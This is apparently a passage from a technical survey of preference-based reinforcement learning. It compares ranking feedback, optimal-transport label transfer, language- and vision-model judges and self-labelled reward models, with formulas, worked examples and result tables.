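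In a trial with 35 participants, average satisfaction was 3.93 out of 5 for the root form and 2.20 for independent pairs. Users said it was convenient to compare each clip with their favourite. The five participants who trained a Cheetah from scratch with 200 answers got 47.7% more reward with the root form. After 800 comparisons, a real robot arm placed a block successfully 50.5% of the time with the root form and 34.4% with independent pairs.

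Theory is less encouraging, because inferred pairs overlap. Hwang and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error contains the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta + 1}{S}}$$

where $S$ is the number of pairs and $\Delta$ is the largest number of other pairs that depend on any one pair. For 25 independent pairs, $\Delta$ is 0 and the factor is 0.20. In a full ranking of ten segments, each pair shares a segment with 16 others, so the factor for all 45 pairs is 0.61. By this worst-case measure, the ranking is worth less than the same number of answers spent on independent pairs. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, similarly observe that earlier guarantees for ranking feedback failed to improve with longer rankings and could even get worse. The case for ranking therefore rests mainly on experiments.

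### Full lists: LiRE

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use binary insertion to build full rankings. Their method, LiRE, learns from a fixed store of behaviour. The person can also declare a tie, which puts the new segment in the same group as the one it was compared with and ends the search early. By default, LiRE starts a new list after every 100 answers. Those answers place about 47 segments in roughly nine groups, which gives about eleven pairs per answer. The segments are less varied than in 100 independent comparisons, which would cover 200 segments.

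LiRE also changes the preference formula. Instead of the Bradley–Terry model's exponentials, it uses the sums directly, after making all rewards positive:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{R(A)}{R(A) + R(B)}$$

The probabilities now depend only on the ratio of the sums. Segments that score 1, 2 and 3 under the usual formula would need scores of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 to produce the same probabilities, so the new formula spreads the best segments further apart. The new formula would also help with independent pairs, so a fair test has to separate its effect from that of the ranking. Choi and colleagues tested each formula with both ranked and independent pairs on eight Meta-World tasks with 500 scripted answers. The average success rates were as follows.

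| | Independent pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential formula | 40.4% | 45.9% |
| Linear formula | 53.7% | 74.8% |

Ranking added 21 points with the linear formula but only five with the usual one, partly because training was short. When Choi and colleagues trained the reward models for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300, ranking raised the average under the usual formula from 56.7% to 74.6%. Longer lists also worked better. With one list of 500 answers instead of five lists of 100, success rose from 95.7% to 99.3% on a lever-pulling task and from 67.2% to 77.7% on a button-pressing task.

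With the linear formula, SeqRank averaged 61.8%, well below LiRE. But Choi and colleagues give SeqRank's yield as 1.39 pairs per answer, the figure for its weaker sequential form, so the root form might have come closer to LiRE. In a small human test on the button task, one of LiRE's authors gave 200 answers for each method. With the linear formula, the success rates were 43.3% for independent pairs, 74.1% for SeqRank and 90.7% for LiRE. The test had only one judge, who was hardly neutral, having helped design LiRE.

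Another drawback of LiRE is that each question depends on the previous answer, so several people can't work on one list at the same time.

### Wrong answers and circular preferences

A wrong answer can produce many wrong labels in a ranking, whereas a wrong answer to an independent question produces only one. Suppose the first question compares the worst of ten segments with the best, and the person presses the wrong key. The worst segment goes to the top of the list, with the best just below it. Every later segment is worse than the best one, so binary insertion places it lower down and never compares it with the segment at the top. Even if all the remaining answers are correct, they can't expose the mistake, so the worst segment stays in first place and nine of the 45 labels are wrong.

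People rarely confuse the best clip with the worst, and confusing neighbours in the ranking does much less damage. Choi and colleagues used a different error pattern, flipping answers at random regardless of how far apart the clips ranked. LiRE's performance fell less than that of independent pairs. On the lever task, LiRE with 30% of its answers flipped did better than independent pairs with none flipped. One likely reason is that LiRE compares most clips several times, so correct answers can limit the damage from wrong ones. Using separate lists also confines each error to the list where it occurred.

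Circular preferences are harder to deal with because nobody has made a mistake. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that they arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, a person may judge door-opening clips by smoothness unless one is at least three seconds faster. Clip A takes 10 seconds, B takes 12 and C takes 14, and each is smoother than the one before. The person prefers C to B and B to A, but prefers A to C because it is four seconds faster. From the first two preferences, a ranking program would infer, without asking, that the person prefers C to A.

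Preferences can also form a circle when a program pools them from several people, even if each person is consistent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three people and three answers, A, B and C. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The program would infer from the first two majorities that A beats C, but two of the three people prefer C.

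*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that a reward model with a single score for each item can't represent a circle either. But if the program had asked about all three pairs, the conflicting answers would have pulled the scores towards a tie. Ranking hides the conflict and trains the model on a clear order. It is unclear how often this happens with robot clips. Participants in the SeqRank trial mostly judged the Cheetah by how far it had moved, as Hwang and colleagues report, and a single criterion like that can't produce a circle.

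### Copying labels to similar clips: VOTP

Ranking can label only segments that a person has already seen in some comparison. VOTP, the method in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, labels pairs of new segments by how closely they resemble the judged ones.

VOTP first renders each segment as a short video and passes it through S3D, a network trained on many clips of everyday human activities. S3D turns the video into a list of numbers called an embedding, and clips with similar content and movement tend to have embeddings close together.

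The program then matches the labelled segments to a new pair by optimal transport, which finds the easiest way to move material from one set of places to another. Each labelled segment is like a pile of sand, and each of the two new segments is like a hole to fill. The piles are all the same size, and so are the holes. Moving sand takes more effort when the two embeddings are further apart, and the program looks for the plan that fills both holes with the least total effort. It uses a fast approximation, which spreads the sand a little more evenly than the exact solution would.

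Take one labelled pair, in which the person preferred the second segment, and one new pair. Suppose the plan moves these amounts:

| | To new segment 1 | To new segment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From labelled segment 1 (lost) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| From labelled segment 2 (won) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Most of the sand from the loser goes to new segment 1, and most of the sand from the winner goes to new segment 2. VOTP measures this pattern with a preference score:

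$$S = \sum_i \sum_j R_{ij}\,(\mu_{i1}\,\mu_{j2} - \mu_{i2}\,\mu_{j1})$$

$\mu_{i1}$ is the amount moved from labelled segment $i$ to new segment 1. $R_{ij}$ is 1 if the person preferred $j$ to $i$, −1 if they preferred $i$ to $j$, and 0 if they called it a tie or never compared the two. Matching the pairs in the same order gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and matching them crosswise gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The difference is 0.15, and each labelled pair appears in the formula once in each direction, so the score is 0.30.

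The program normalises the score by dividing it by the largest possible value. A perfect match would move 0.5 from the loser to new segment 1 and 0.5 from the winner to new segment 2, giving the maximum score of 2 × 0.25 = 0.50. The normalised score is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, and because it is positive, the program labels new segment 2 as better. If equal amounts had moved from each labelled segment to both new ones, the score would have been zero.

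Finally, VOTP keeps the label only if the absolute value of the normalised score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.15 or 0.2 for locomotion and 0.35 to 0.45 for Meta-World. With ten labelled pairs, the score works much like a vote. If every labelled segment sent all its sand to one new segment, the normalised score would be the number of labelled pairs that favour new segment 2 minus the number that favour new segment 1, divided by ten, so a threshold of 0.45 would require a margin of at least five votes.

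The transport plan must give both new segments the same total weight, so it divides the labelled segments evenly between them. Even if both new segments show good attempts, the plan matches one of them with more of the losers, which makes sense when the goal is to decide which segment is better. Methods that used only similarity, such as copying the label of the most similar labelled pair, performed clearly worse in the experiments.

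### Results from ten labelled pairs

The researchers started from ten labelled pairs and sampled 10,000 unlabelled pairs for locomotion and 50,000 for Meta-World. The locomotion data came from D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded robot behaviour. A scripted teacher supplied the ten labels for every dataset except one hopping dataset, which had human labels. The table shows averages over four datasets in each collection, with five runs per dataset. The averages for SURF and LiRE are recalculated from the individual scores because the paper's printed averages don't match those scores.

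| Source of the reward | D4RL score | Meta-World success |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 93.6 | 71.0% |
| Zero reward for every step | 50.4 | 51.4% |
| Ten labelled pairs only | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| SURF | 60.7 | 49.0% |
| LiRE | 84.9 | 64.0% |
| VOTP | 92.8 | 67.6% |

VOTP nearly matched the true reward in both collections. On Meta-World, its success rate was more than double that of a reward model trained on the ten labels alone, but that model did worse than zero reward. VOTP beat zero reward by 16 points. Offline algorithms tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour, so they can do fairly well without learning any reward. On one of the walking datasets, zero reward scored 100.7 and the true reward only 109.9, so a good score there is weak evidence that the labels helped.

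Self-labelling can hurt performance when there are very few human labels. On the hopping dataset with human labels, training on the ten labels alone scored 36.5, while SURF, a self-labelling method, scored 9.3 and VOTP scored 91.1. The paper attributes SURF's drop to a poorly trained reward model, whose inaccurate pseudo-labels then reinforced its errors. Even with so few labels, SURF did help on Meta-World and on one walking dataset.

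VOTP's lead over LiRE is less secure. On D4RL it came entirely from the same hopping dataset, where LiRE scored 52.1, and on Meta-World entirely from a plate-sliding task. LiRE's average was slightly higher on the remaining datasets in each collection. That is surprising because, without ties, ten answers can rank only about five segments, which form just ten pairs. The number of comparisons therefore can't explain why LiRE did so much better than a method using ten independent pairs.

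The researchers also checked VOTP's labels against the scripted teacher's, leaving out ties. Accuracy was between 90.3% and 98.8% on six of the seven datasets. It was 67.0% on Sweep Into, where the arm pushes a puck into a hole. The policy for that task still succeeded 57.6% of the time, compared with 46.6% for zero reward.

The researchers tested whether irrelevant changes in appearance would mislead the matching by altering the unlabelled videos of two Meta-World tasks and leaving the labelled ones unchanged. Average success was 77.6% with unaltered videos, 78.4% to 81.6% with different lighting, and 73.6% to 74.6% with new textures or moving video backgrounds. The reward model and the policy used the simulator's states, not the videos, so the changes could affect only the labels.

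On a real Sawyer arm, a person labelled five pairs for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. VOTP succeeded in eight of ten banana attempts and seven of ten drawer attempts, while training on the human labels alone succeeded in five of ten at each task. These differences could easily be due to chance. In one failed banana attempt, though, the reward model trained only on human labels gave high rewards to the failing steps, while VOTP's gave them low rewards.

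### What the video model contributes

S3D supplies a measure of similarity from outside the learner, but it has no information about which behaviour the user wants, so the ten human labels determine which direction is better. The measure seems to depend on movement as well as appearance, since video models generally gave better results than single-image models, especially on walking and door opening.

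These experiments don't show that the added comparisons were the best use of that information. In simulation, the baseline trained on ten labels used only states, so the experiments didn't test whether it would have performed as well if its reward model had received the video embeddings directly. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* shows that unlabelled behaviour can be useful without added comparisons. Its method first learns from the recorded data where each action tends to lead, then uses only the human labels to choose which outcomes to aim for.

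Visual similarity is least reliable when a small detail decides the preference. STRAPPER's example of two almost identical drives, one of which hits a pedestrian, would also be difficult for VOTP, because the clips could have nearly the same embedding. The puck in Sweep Into may be a milder case, since a few centimetres decide whether it drops into the hole, although the paper doesn't explain the low accuracy there. A camera also can't show how hard a gripper is squeezing. And with only ten labelled pairs, a coincidence in the sample can look like a preference. If the arm approached from the left in most of the winning clips, VOTP could favour new clips with the same approach. A higher threshold wouldn't remove those labels, because the labelled pairs would agree.

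## Can a language or vision model supply the comparisons?

VOTP's video network measured how similar clips were, but it still needed ten human answers to show which kind was better. A judge model can also judge which kind is better, using a written description of the goal. A person writes one description per task, and the model then compares as many pairs as the budget allows.

### How behaviour becomes a question

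A language model reads text, so a program first has to write each segment out. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this for Meta-World tasks by listing the coordinates of the gripper and the object at each of ten steps, along with the target position. The prompt contains the goal, such as pressing a button, both segments, and two questions: whether the segments differ in how well they achieve the goal, and which does better. The model must end its answer with 1 or 2 for the better segment, or 0 for unsure. The program turns that digit into a label, and the reward model trains on it with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

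A vision-language model can compare camera images instead. RL-VLM-F, which later papers use as a baseline, calls the model twice to compare two frames. The first call asks the model to describe both frames and say whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The second passes that description back and asks for a 0, a 1, or a −1 if the model is unsure. Tu and colleagues point out that a single frame can't show whether the arm is approaching an object or moving away from it. Lists of coordinates can show this, but they require the exact position of every relevant object. A simulator provides these positions, while a real robot would have to measure them.

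The goal description can specify much of how the model should compare images. For a button task, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) told the model to rank images mainly by how much of the grey shaft behind the button was still visible, and to ignore the gripper unless the shafts looked equally long. These instructions are close to a hand-written reward, except that nobody had to write code to measure the shaft.

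### RL-SaLLM-F: judging pairs and imagining better ones

Tu and colleagues first replaced PEBBLE's scripted teacher with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap language model from OpenAI. On Button Press, its labels agreed with the scripted teacher's only 58.2% of the time, and the policy stayed poor throughout training. They attribute this to what they call query ambiguity. Early in training, the robot arm may drift upwards in one segment and left in the other without getting near the button in either, so even a person would struggle to choose between them. The scripted teacher avoids this problem because it can always compare the summed rewards of the two segments.

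RL-SaLLM-F, presented at the AAMAS conference in 2025, keeps PEBBLE's loop and adds two steps. The program asks the model about each pair twice, swapping the order of the segments the second time, and keeps the label only if the model picks the same segment both times. Discarding the inconsistent pairs worked better than treating them as ties.

On four tasks, the check discarded between 34% and 38% of the pairs. On Button Press, 72.3% of the remaining labels agreed with the scripted teacher. So for that task, out of every 100 pairs, the program discarded about 37 and kept about 46 correct labels and 17 wrong ones. The model made those 17 mistakes in both orders, so swapping the segments couldn't reveal them.

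If a pair passes, the program prompts the language model to write a new segment that starts from the same state as the better of the two and achieves the goal more fully. The program checks only the new segment's format and number of steps. It then stores the imagined segment and the better real one as another comparison, with the imagined one labeled as preferred. No model or person judges this second pair, so the label relies on the assumption that the language model followed the prompt.

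An example in the paper's appendix shows what can go wrong at both steps. In the first segment, the gripper starts 0.36 units from the button and drifts to 0.39. In the second, it starts 0.51 units away and moves to 0.49. GPT-4o-mini chose the second segment regardless of the order in which the two were presented, because the gripper was heading towards the button. That is defensible, although the gripper was always closer in the first segment. But its explanation also cited the gripper's x-coordinate in the first segment as being well below the button's, when the difference was never more than 0.09, compared with 0.36 in the segment it preferred.

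The imagined segment then begins where the second one did. The gripper barely moves for the first five states, then jumps 0.51 units straight to the button in the sixth. That jump is about 35 times the longest step in either real segment, although the prompt asked for smooth movement.

Tu and colleagues argue that imagined segments needn't obey physics, because the program uses them only to train a reward model that scores one state at a time. The argument mostly works in this example, because a gripper on a pressed button is in a good state however it got there, and most of the other imagined states are ones a real arm could be in. It would fail for a preference about the movement itself, such as gentleness, or if an imagined segment included a state the arm could never reach, since the reward model would then learn to give high reward to something the policy can't achieve.

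### How it compared with a teacher that sees the true reward

Tu and colleagues tested RL-SaLLM-F on eight Meta-World tasks, with a budget of 2,000 pairs and five runs per task. They compared it with PEBBLE, which had the same budget but a scripted teacher, and with soft actor-critic trained directly on the true reward. On Button Press and Drawer Open, RL-SaLLM-F outperformed PEBBLE and matched soft actor-critic. On some other tasks it learned more slowly than PEBBLE. Its final success rates on six of the tasks averaged 75.0%, ranging from 57.1% for pulling a handle to 89.5% for opening a door. In three simulated mazes its average score was 39.3, compared with 36.8 for PEBBLE, although PEBBLE did better in one of them.

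Tu and colleagues offer the comparison for reference only, since their method doesn't use the true reward. Their method also has an advantage despite the equal budgets. On Button Press, roughly 1,270 of the 2,000 pairs would have passed the check, and each could add an imagined comparison, for a total of up to 2,500.

It is still odd that labels could compete with perfect ones when more than a quarter were wrong, since randomly flipping 10% of labels did serious damage in B-Pref. One likely reason is that the judge's mistakes aren't random. If most of them fall on pairs with nearly equal rewards, they do little harm, because the scripted teacher's label means little there. Tu and colleagues suggest something similar but don't report how the judge's accuracy varied with the difference in reward.

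The imagined comparisons mattered more than the judged pairs. Without them, success was notably poor on the four tasks tested. Training on imagined comparisons alone progressed quickly at first but then became unstable, so the judged pairs also helped. On average, the imagined segments earned more true reward than the real segments the model had preferred, which supports the assumption behind their labels.

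Label accuracy on Button Press was 64.8% without imagined comparisons and 72.3% with them. This doesn't mean the judge improved, because each agent generates its own behaviour and a better agent produces pairs that are easier to judge. Tu and colleagues ran a fairer test on a fixed public dataset for three tasks. Reward models trained with imagined comparisons ranked 74.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 66.9% for those trained without them.

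A larger judge gave better labels. On Drawer Open, GPT-4o agreed with the scripted teacher 80.1% of the time, against 73.9% for GPT-4o-mini, and its policy also performed better. Many early pairs are close, but GPT-4o-mini called only 0.8% of the pairs ties, compared with 28.5% for GPT-4o. A full training run with GPT-4o-mini cost about $2.19, and GPT-4o cost about 20 times as much.

### Ranking several images at once

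Comparing pairs suits people, who find long rankings tiring, but a vision-language model can rank several images in a single call. Katkuri and colleagues tested in August 2026 whether this produces better policies. They trained the reward model on whole rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items. If the judge ranks $K$ images from 1 (best) to $K$ (worst), the loss is

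$$L = -\log \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R(k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{R(j)}}$$

Each fraction is the probability of picking the next image in the ranking from those that remain. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the model picks the best of three with probability 0.67 and the better of the remaining two with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49. With two images, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

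The alternative to the Plackett–Luce loss is to split each ranking into all its pairs and use the ordinary pairwise loss. Both push the scores in similar ways. If three images start with equal scores, the Plackett–Luce loss pushes them, from best to worst, by +0.67, +0.17 and −0.83, and splitting the ranking pushes them by +1, 0 and −1. The resulting policies should therefore differ only slightly.

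The experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, on three Meta-World tasks. After a warm-up phase, the program drew images at random from the replay buffer and collected four judgements in each of 182 rounds. The table shows success rates averaged over five runs. The oracle used the simulator's ground truth instead of a judge.

| Feedback format | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
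| Two images, one call | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Two images, two calls (RL-VLM-F) | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| 3 / 4 / 5 images, Plackett–Luce | 74 / 86 / 81% | 40 / 48 / 54% | 22 / 41 / 26% |
| 3 / 4 / 5 images, split into pairs | 83 / 84 / 89% | 44 / 52 / 47% | 36 / 45 / 7% |
| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

No format was best on every task. Pairs did best on Drawer Open, three points ahead of the best ranking method. Plackett–Luce with five images did best on Door Close, 15 points ahead of pairs, and splitting rankings of four did best on Button Press, seven points ahead. But the runs varied widely, with standard errors of 13 to 22 points on Door Close. Katkuri and colleagues compared Plackett–Luce with splitting at each ranking size and found no significant difference after correcting for multiple tests. They also note that on every task at least one ranking size was competitive, but choosing the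 best of three sizes after seeing the results favours rankings. With four images throughout, the averages over the three tasks were 58% for Plackett–Luce, 60% for splitting, and 55% and 53% for the two pairwise methods.

Each ranking of five images contains ten pairs, so splitting the rankings into pairs produced about 7,280 comparisons, while the pairwise methods produced 728 from the same number of judgements. The ranking method still averaged only 48%, lower than either pairwise method. This may be partly because pairs from the same ranking overlap. The prompt also required a complete ranking even when differences were subtle, which would have forced the judge to guess about similar images.

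The choice of images seems to matter more than their number. In a smaller test on Drawer Open, with one ranking of three images per round, the success rate was 27% with random images and 93% with images from different stages of the task. Each figure averages only three runs, but the difference is far larger than any between the formats on that task.

### What the judge can see

RL-VLM-F's results on Drawer Open depend heavily on the set-up. Katkuri and colleagues report 92% success. When Tu and colleagues ran the method with GPT-4o, the gripper found the handle but almost never opened the drawer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 11.3% in *SPEAR*. Both the judge models and the images differed between tests. Katkuri's team moved the camera to focus on the object and made the robot transparent so that it wouldn't block the view, while Tu's team left the arm visible and randomised the starting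 positions. Katkuri and colleagues say that they needed several trials and camera settings to find tasks that worked, and that grasping was especially hard to judge. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policies in their preliminary tests.

Wu and colleagues found two systematic errors with RL-VLM-F's prompt. The model disproportionately favoured the second candidate, and it sometimes attributed features of one candidate's images to the other. An order-swap check removes the position error, since a judge that always chose the second candidate would fail it every time, but it requires a second call to the model. The check could still miss mixed-up features. SPEAR instead has the model analyse each segment separately before comparing them, and encourages it to abstain when the evidence is weak.

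An abstention still uses up a call to the judge, so SPEAR also trains a small network to predict whether the judge will answer. SPEAR multiplies that probability by the information an answer would give the reward model, and asks about pairs for which the product is high. On six Meta-World tasks, SPEAR averaged 88.2% success, compared with 65.3% for RL-VLM-F. However, SPEAR also starts training on a rough reward function written by the vision-language model, so choosing better pairs accounts for only part of the gain.

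Some errors occur because the images are hard to compare. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes pairs in which the robot has better control of the object in one image, but the object is closer to the goal in the other. The correct label then depends on which matters more, and a 2D image from a fixed camera may not contain enough information to determine the true label.

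That paper limits the harm by keeping a true success signal and using the judge's labels only for an additional reward. The agent gains this reward when the learned score rises from one step to the next and loses it when the score falls, so it can't gain reward by going back and forth. On the door task, agents still learned when every label was wrong, and did better than agents trained on the success signal alone. An agent can evidently improve with wrong labels, so an experiment that compares a judge's labels only with no labels could give the judge too much credit.

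### Labels carried over from other tasks

Judge models like these get the goal only from a prompt. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, train a model to recognise preferences on some tasks and use it to label others. These preferences concern style, such as whether the robot grasps a cup low or high. The labels name a style without ranking it, so they aren't comparisons. If a user asked for a low grasp, the labels would provide comparisons, since every low demonstration would rank above every high one. Hong and colleagues instead use the labels directly as commands.

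The method, SPT, starts from a vision-language model with an added component that outputs robot actions. On source tasks with known styles, the model learns to follow commands such as "grasp low" and to answer questions such as "Did the robot grasp the object low or high?" To answer, it uses three camera frames and the gripper's position and orientation in each. SPT then freezes a copy of the trained model and uses it to label the styles in 100 demonstrations of a new task. A second copy trains on those demonstrations, with each predicted style added to the instruction.

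Hong and colleagues checked the labels against the true styles, which they hid from the learner. Across five kinds of preference in simulation, 96.4% of the labels were correct. An off-the-shelf model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered 51.8% of the same two-way questions correctly, barely better than chance. But it didn't receive the gripper readings, so training on the source tasks may not explain the whole difference.

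The trained policies followed the requested style in 83.8% of attempts, compared with 59.4% for policies trained on the new task without style labels. Task success hardly changed (89.2% against 88.0%). On a real robot arm, the learned style carried over from moving objects around an obstacle to pushing a bowl, and from air hockey to billiards. SPT followed the request in 37 of 40 trials, and the version without labels did so in 21.

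Controls on two of the preferences show that the content of the labels mattered. All of these policies started from the same source-trained model.

| Labels on the new task | Placement followed | Grasp height followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 50% |
| SPT's labels, shuffled | 50% | 55% |
| SPT's labels | 83% | 90% |
| True labels | 98% | 96% |

For grasp height, the recogniser labelled every demonstration correctly, so the policies in the last two rows trained on identical labels. The six-point gap between them must come from something other than labelling errors, such as variation between runs. For placement, a tenth of the labels were wrong, and the gap was 15 points.

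SPT saves labelling only if people reuse the recogniser. In simulation, each preference required 1,600 labelled source demonstrations, while the new task had 100 demonstrations. Training on only ten of those 100, with true labels, and discarding the rest gave 75% and 86%. The recogniser also cannot abstain, so it would give a demonstration in an unfamiliar style one of the two known labels.

### Are these the learner's own labels?

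In RL-SaLLM-F, the language model is separate from the reward model and doesn't change during training, so its feedback can still contradict the reward model's mistakes. The method therefore isn't self-training in the sense that SURF is, although the language model adds to its own feedback and the paper's title uses the term "self-augmented". The agent affects the feedback indirectly, because its policy determines which behaviour the language model is given to compare.

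SPT is closer to self-training. The recogniser and the policy come from the same source-trained model, and a frozen copy of that model labels the data used to train another copy. But the information in the labels comes from known styles on other tasks, and the policy's later mistakes can't alter the labels. When a language model judges its own text, the labels may not be independent of the policy even in this way.

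A judge adds general knowledge that a reward model can't learn from a few hundred comparisons, such as that a drawer has to slide outwards to open. RL-SaLLM-F makes the fullest use of this knowledge, because its imagined segments can include a pressed button before the robot has ever pressed one. Without them, the reward model would have no examples of success until the agent succeeded by accident. SURF's pseudo-labels can't supply those examples any earlier, because they cover only behaviour already in the replay buffer.

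Nearly all the results with general judges come from tasks with an obvious goal, with success measured by the simulator's own criterion. A simple automatic score of the outcome could replace the judge on these tasks. It is much less clear whether a general judge can apply a user's preferences about how the robot moves. Qwen3-VL-4B's answers about grasp height and clearance were near random, which is not encouraging, although it is a small model.

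## Does self-labelling work for reward models of language models?

A robot's reward model adds up scores over the steps of a segment. A reward model for a language model takes a prompt and a response and gives the whole response one score. A comparison consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, with the two scores in place of the two sums. Unlabelled pairs are still easy to produce, because a language model can write as many responses as needed. But SURF's cropping doesn't transfer well to text, because cutting the last few sentences of a response may remove the part that made it good.

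Researchers have tried self-labelling in two ways. In the first, a reward model labels extra pairs of responses for its own training, and a language model then learns from the finished reward model. In the second, a single language model writes the responses, judges them and trains on those judgments, so the same error can affect both its responses and its judgments.

### Reward models that label their own pairs

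In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied pseudo-labels with a confidence threshold to text, in a method called SSRM. In most of their experiments, the reward model was a language model that read the prompt and both responses and output the letter A or B. The probability of the letter was the predicted preference. They randomised the order of the responses because language models tend to favour one position.

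The model first trains on the labelled share of the data. Then, in each of three rounds, it labels every unlabelled pair and continues training on the original labels and those of its own labels with a probability of at least 0.8. This threshold is much looser than SURF's. A pair that barely passes has a slope of 0.2, twenty times that of a pair at 0.99.

He et al. combined eight public datasets into about 700,000 labelled pairs and hid most of the labels. Google's small Gemma 2B model started with a quarter of the labels (175,000), and Meta's Llama 3 8B with a sixteenth (about 44,000). Even 44,000 labels is far more than the few hundred comparisons common in robotics. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

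| Training | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled share only | 52.4% | 68.8% |
| After one round of self-labelling | 55.3% | 79.0% |
| After two rounds | 62.2% | 82.8% |
| After three rounds | 62.5% | 84.2% |
| All original labels | 65.8% | 86.2% |

Self-labelling closed about three quarters of the gap to full labelling for Gemma and nearly nine tenths for Llama 3. Some of this gain may come from repetition, because the model retrains on the original labels in every round. The gain also depends on how many labels the model starts with. He et al. gave Llama 3 only a sixteenth of the labels because training on a larger share, such as a quarter, left little room for improvement.

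Self-labelling did not correct a mistake that Gemma also learned from the original labels. The correct response tends to be the shorter one in RewardBench's Chat Hard section and the longer one in its Chat section. Gemma scored 50.0% on Chat Hard before any training, 36.0% after training on the labelled share, and 35.7% after three rounds of self-labelling. Training on all the original labels brought it to only 37.5%. Llama 3 improved on Chat Hard, from 40.8% to 59.2%, and He and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to Llama 3's larger capacity.

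Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, change the filter according to the state of the reward model. Their reward model gives each answer its own probability of being good. The program first looks for pairs in which one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. If it finds enough (600 on one dataset), the model trains on them. If not, the program looks for pairs whose probabilities differ by more than 0.3, such as two good answers at 0.95 and 0.60. If too few pairs pass that test too, training stops.

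These rules are lenient. A pair at 0.56 and 0.44 counts as clear-cut, although the model is almost undecided about both answers. The loss also pushes harder than cross-entropy does on confident pairs:

$$L = \max\left(0,\; m - (r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})\right)$$

Here $m$ is the margin by which the better answer should win. The slope of the loss has size 1 until the gap reaches $m$, then drops to zero. So the effect of a self-generated label, whether right or wrong, doesn't fade gradually as the model becomes more confident.

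Huang and colleagues started from 15% of the labels and tested three language models on four datasets. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was 61.9% with only the 15%, 69.8% after self-labelling, and 70.1% with all the labels. In five combinations, self-labelling was more accurate than using all the labels. The most striking gain was on a dataset of ratings for helpful and harmless replies, where Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 68.6%, compared with 70.5% with all the labels.

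On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, the same model scored 69.0% with 15% of the labels, 69.0% with all of them, and 70.8% after self-labelling. Since the remaining 85% of the labels didn't improve the score, the model's guesses at them probably didn't add information. The gain more likely came from the extra rounds of training, the filter or chance, any of which could also have contributed to the larger gains.

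### Labelling one response at a time

SSRM and Self-Evolved Reward Learning both learn a single standard of quality for all users. PerSPL, the method of Xu and colleagues, learns a separate standard for each user from 9 to 150 comparisons per person. It also uses a shared pool of unlabelled responses, and it can label the same response "good" for one user and "bad" for another.

The pool contains single responses, not pairs, so separating good responses from bad ones with a single cut-off requires scores that are comparable across prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't ensure this. It uses only score differences, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves it unchanged. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the preferred and rejected responses score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. Both pairs are in the right order, but no single cut-off works because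 the rejected response at 100 scores far above the preferred response at 1. The scores correctly order three of the four possible pairings of a preferred response with a rejected one.

Centring each pair on zero turns both pairs into (0.5, −0.5). All four matches are then correct, and a cut-off at zero works. PerSPL doesn't subtract the average directly, because a single response has no partner to average with. Instead, it adds a penalty during training on the labelled pairs:

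$$L_{\text{centre}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{r^{+} + r^{-}}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

where $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. The hope is that a model that has learned to centre the labelled pairs will also give comparable scores to new responses.

The program next converts each score into a probability that the response is good. For each user, it lists the scores of the labelled responses, marks the preferred ones 1 and the rejected ones 0, and fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. Suppose a user's three comparisons have scores of (0.9, −0.8), (0.4, 0.2) and (−0.1, −0.3), with the preferred response first. From lowest score to highest, the marks are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The middle two fall from 1 to 0, so the fit averages them, giving 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. An unlabelled response that scores 0.6 gets a probability of 1 and the label "good",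 and one that scores −0.5 gets a probability of 0 and the label "bad". One that scores 0.1 gets a probability of 0.5, so the program leaves it out.

The loss then treats an accepted response as if it had been compared with an imaginary response scored at the user's cut-off. The cut-off is the lowest score where the curve reaches 0.5, which is −0.1 in the example. Training pushes the scores of good responses above the cut-off and those of bad responses below it.

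Only labelled comparisons shape the curve, so pseudo-labels can't directly raise the confidence that the program assigns to them. But the reward model also trains on those labelled comparisons. A model usually separates its training examples more cleanly than new ones, so the curve probably still overstates how reliable the pseudo-labels are.

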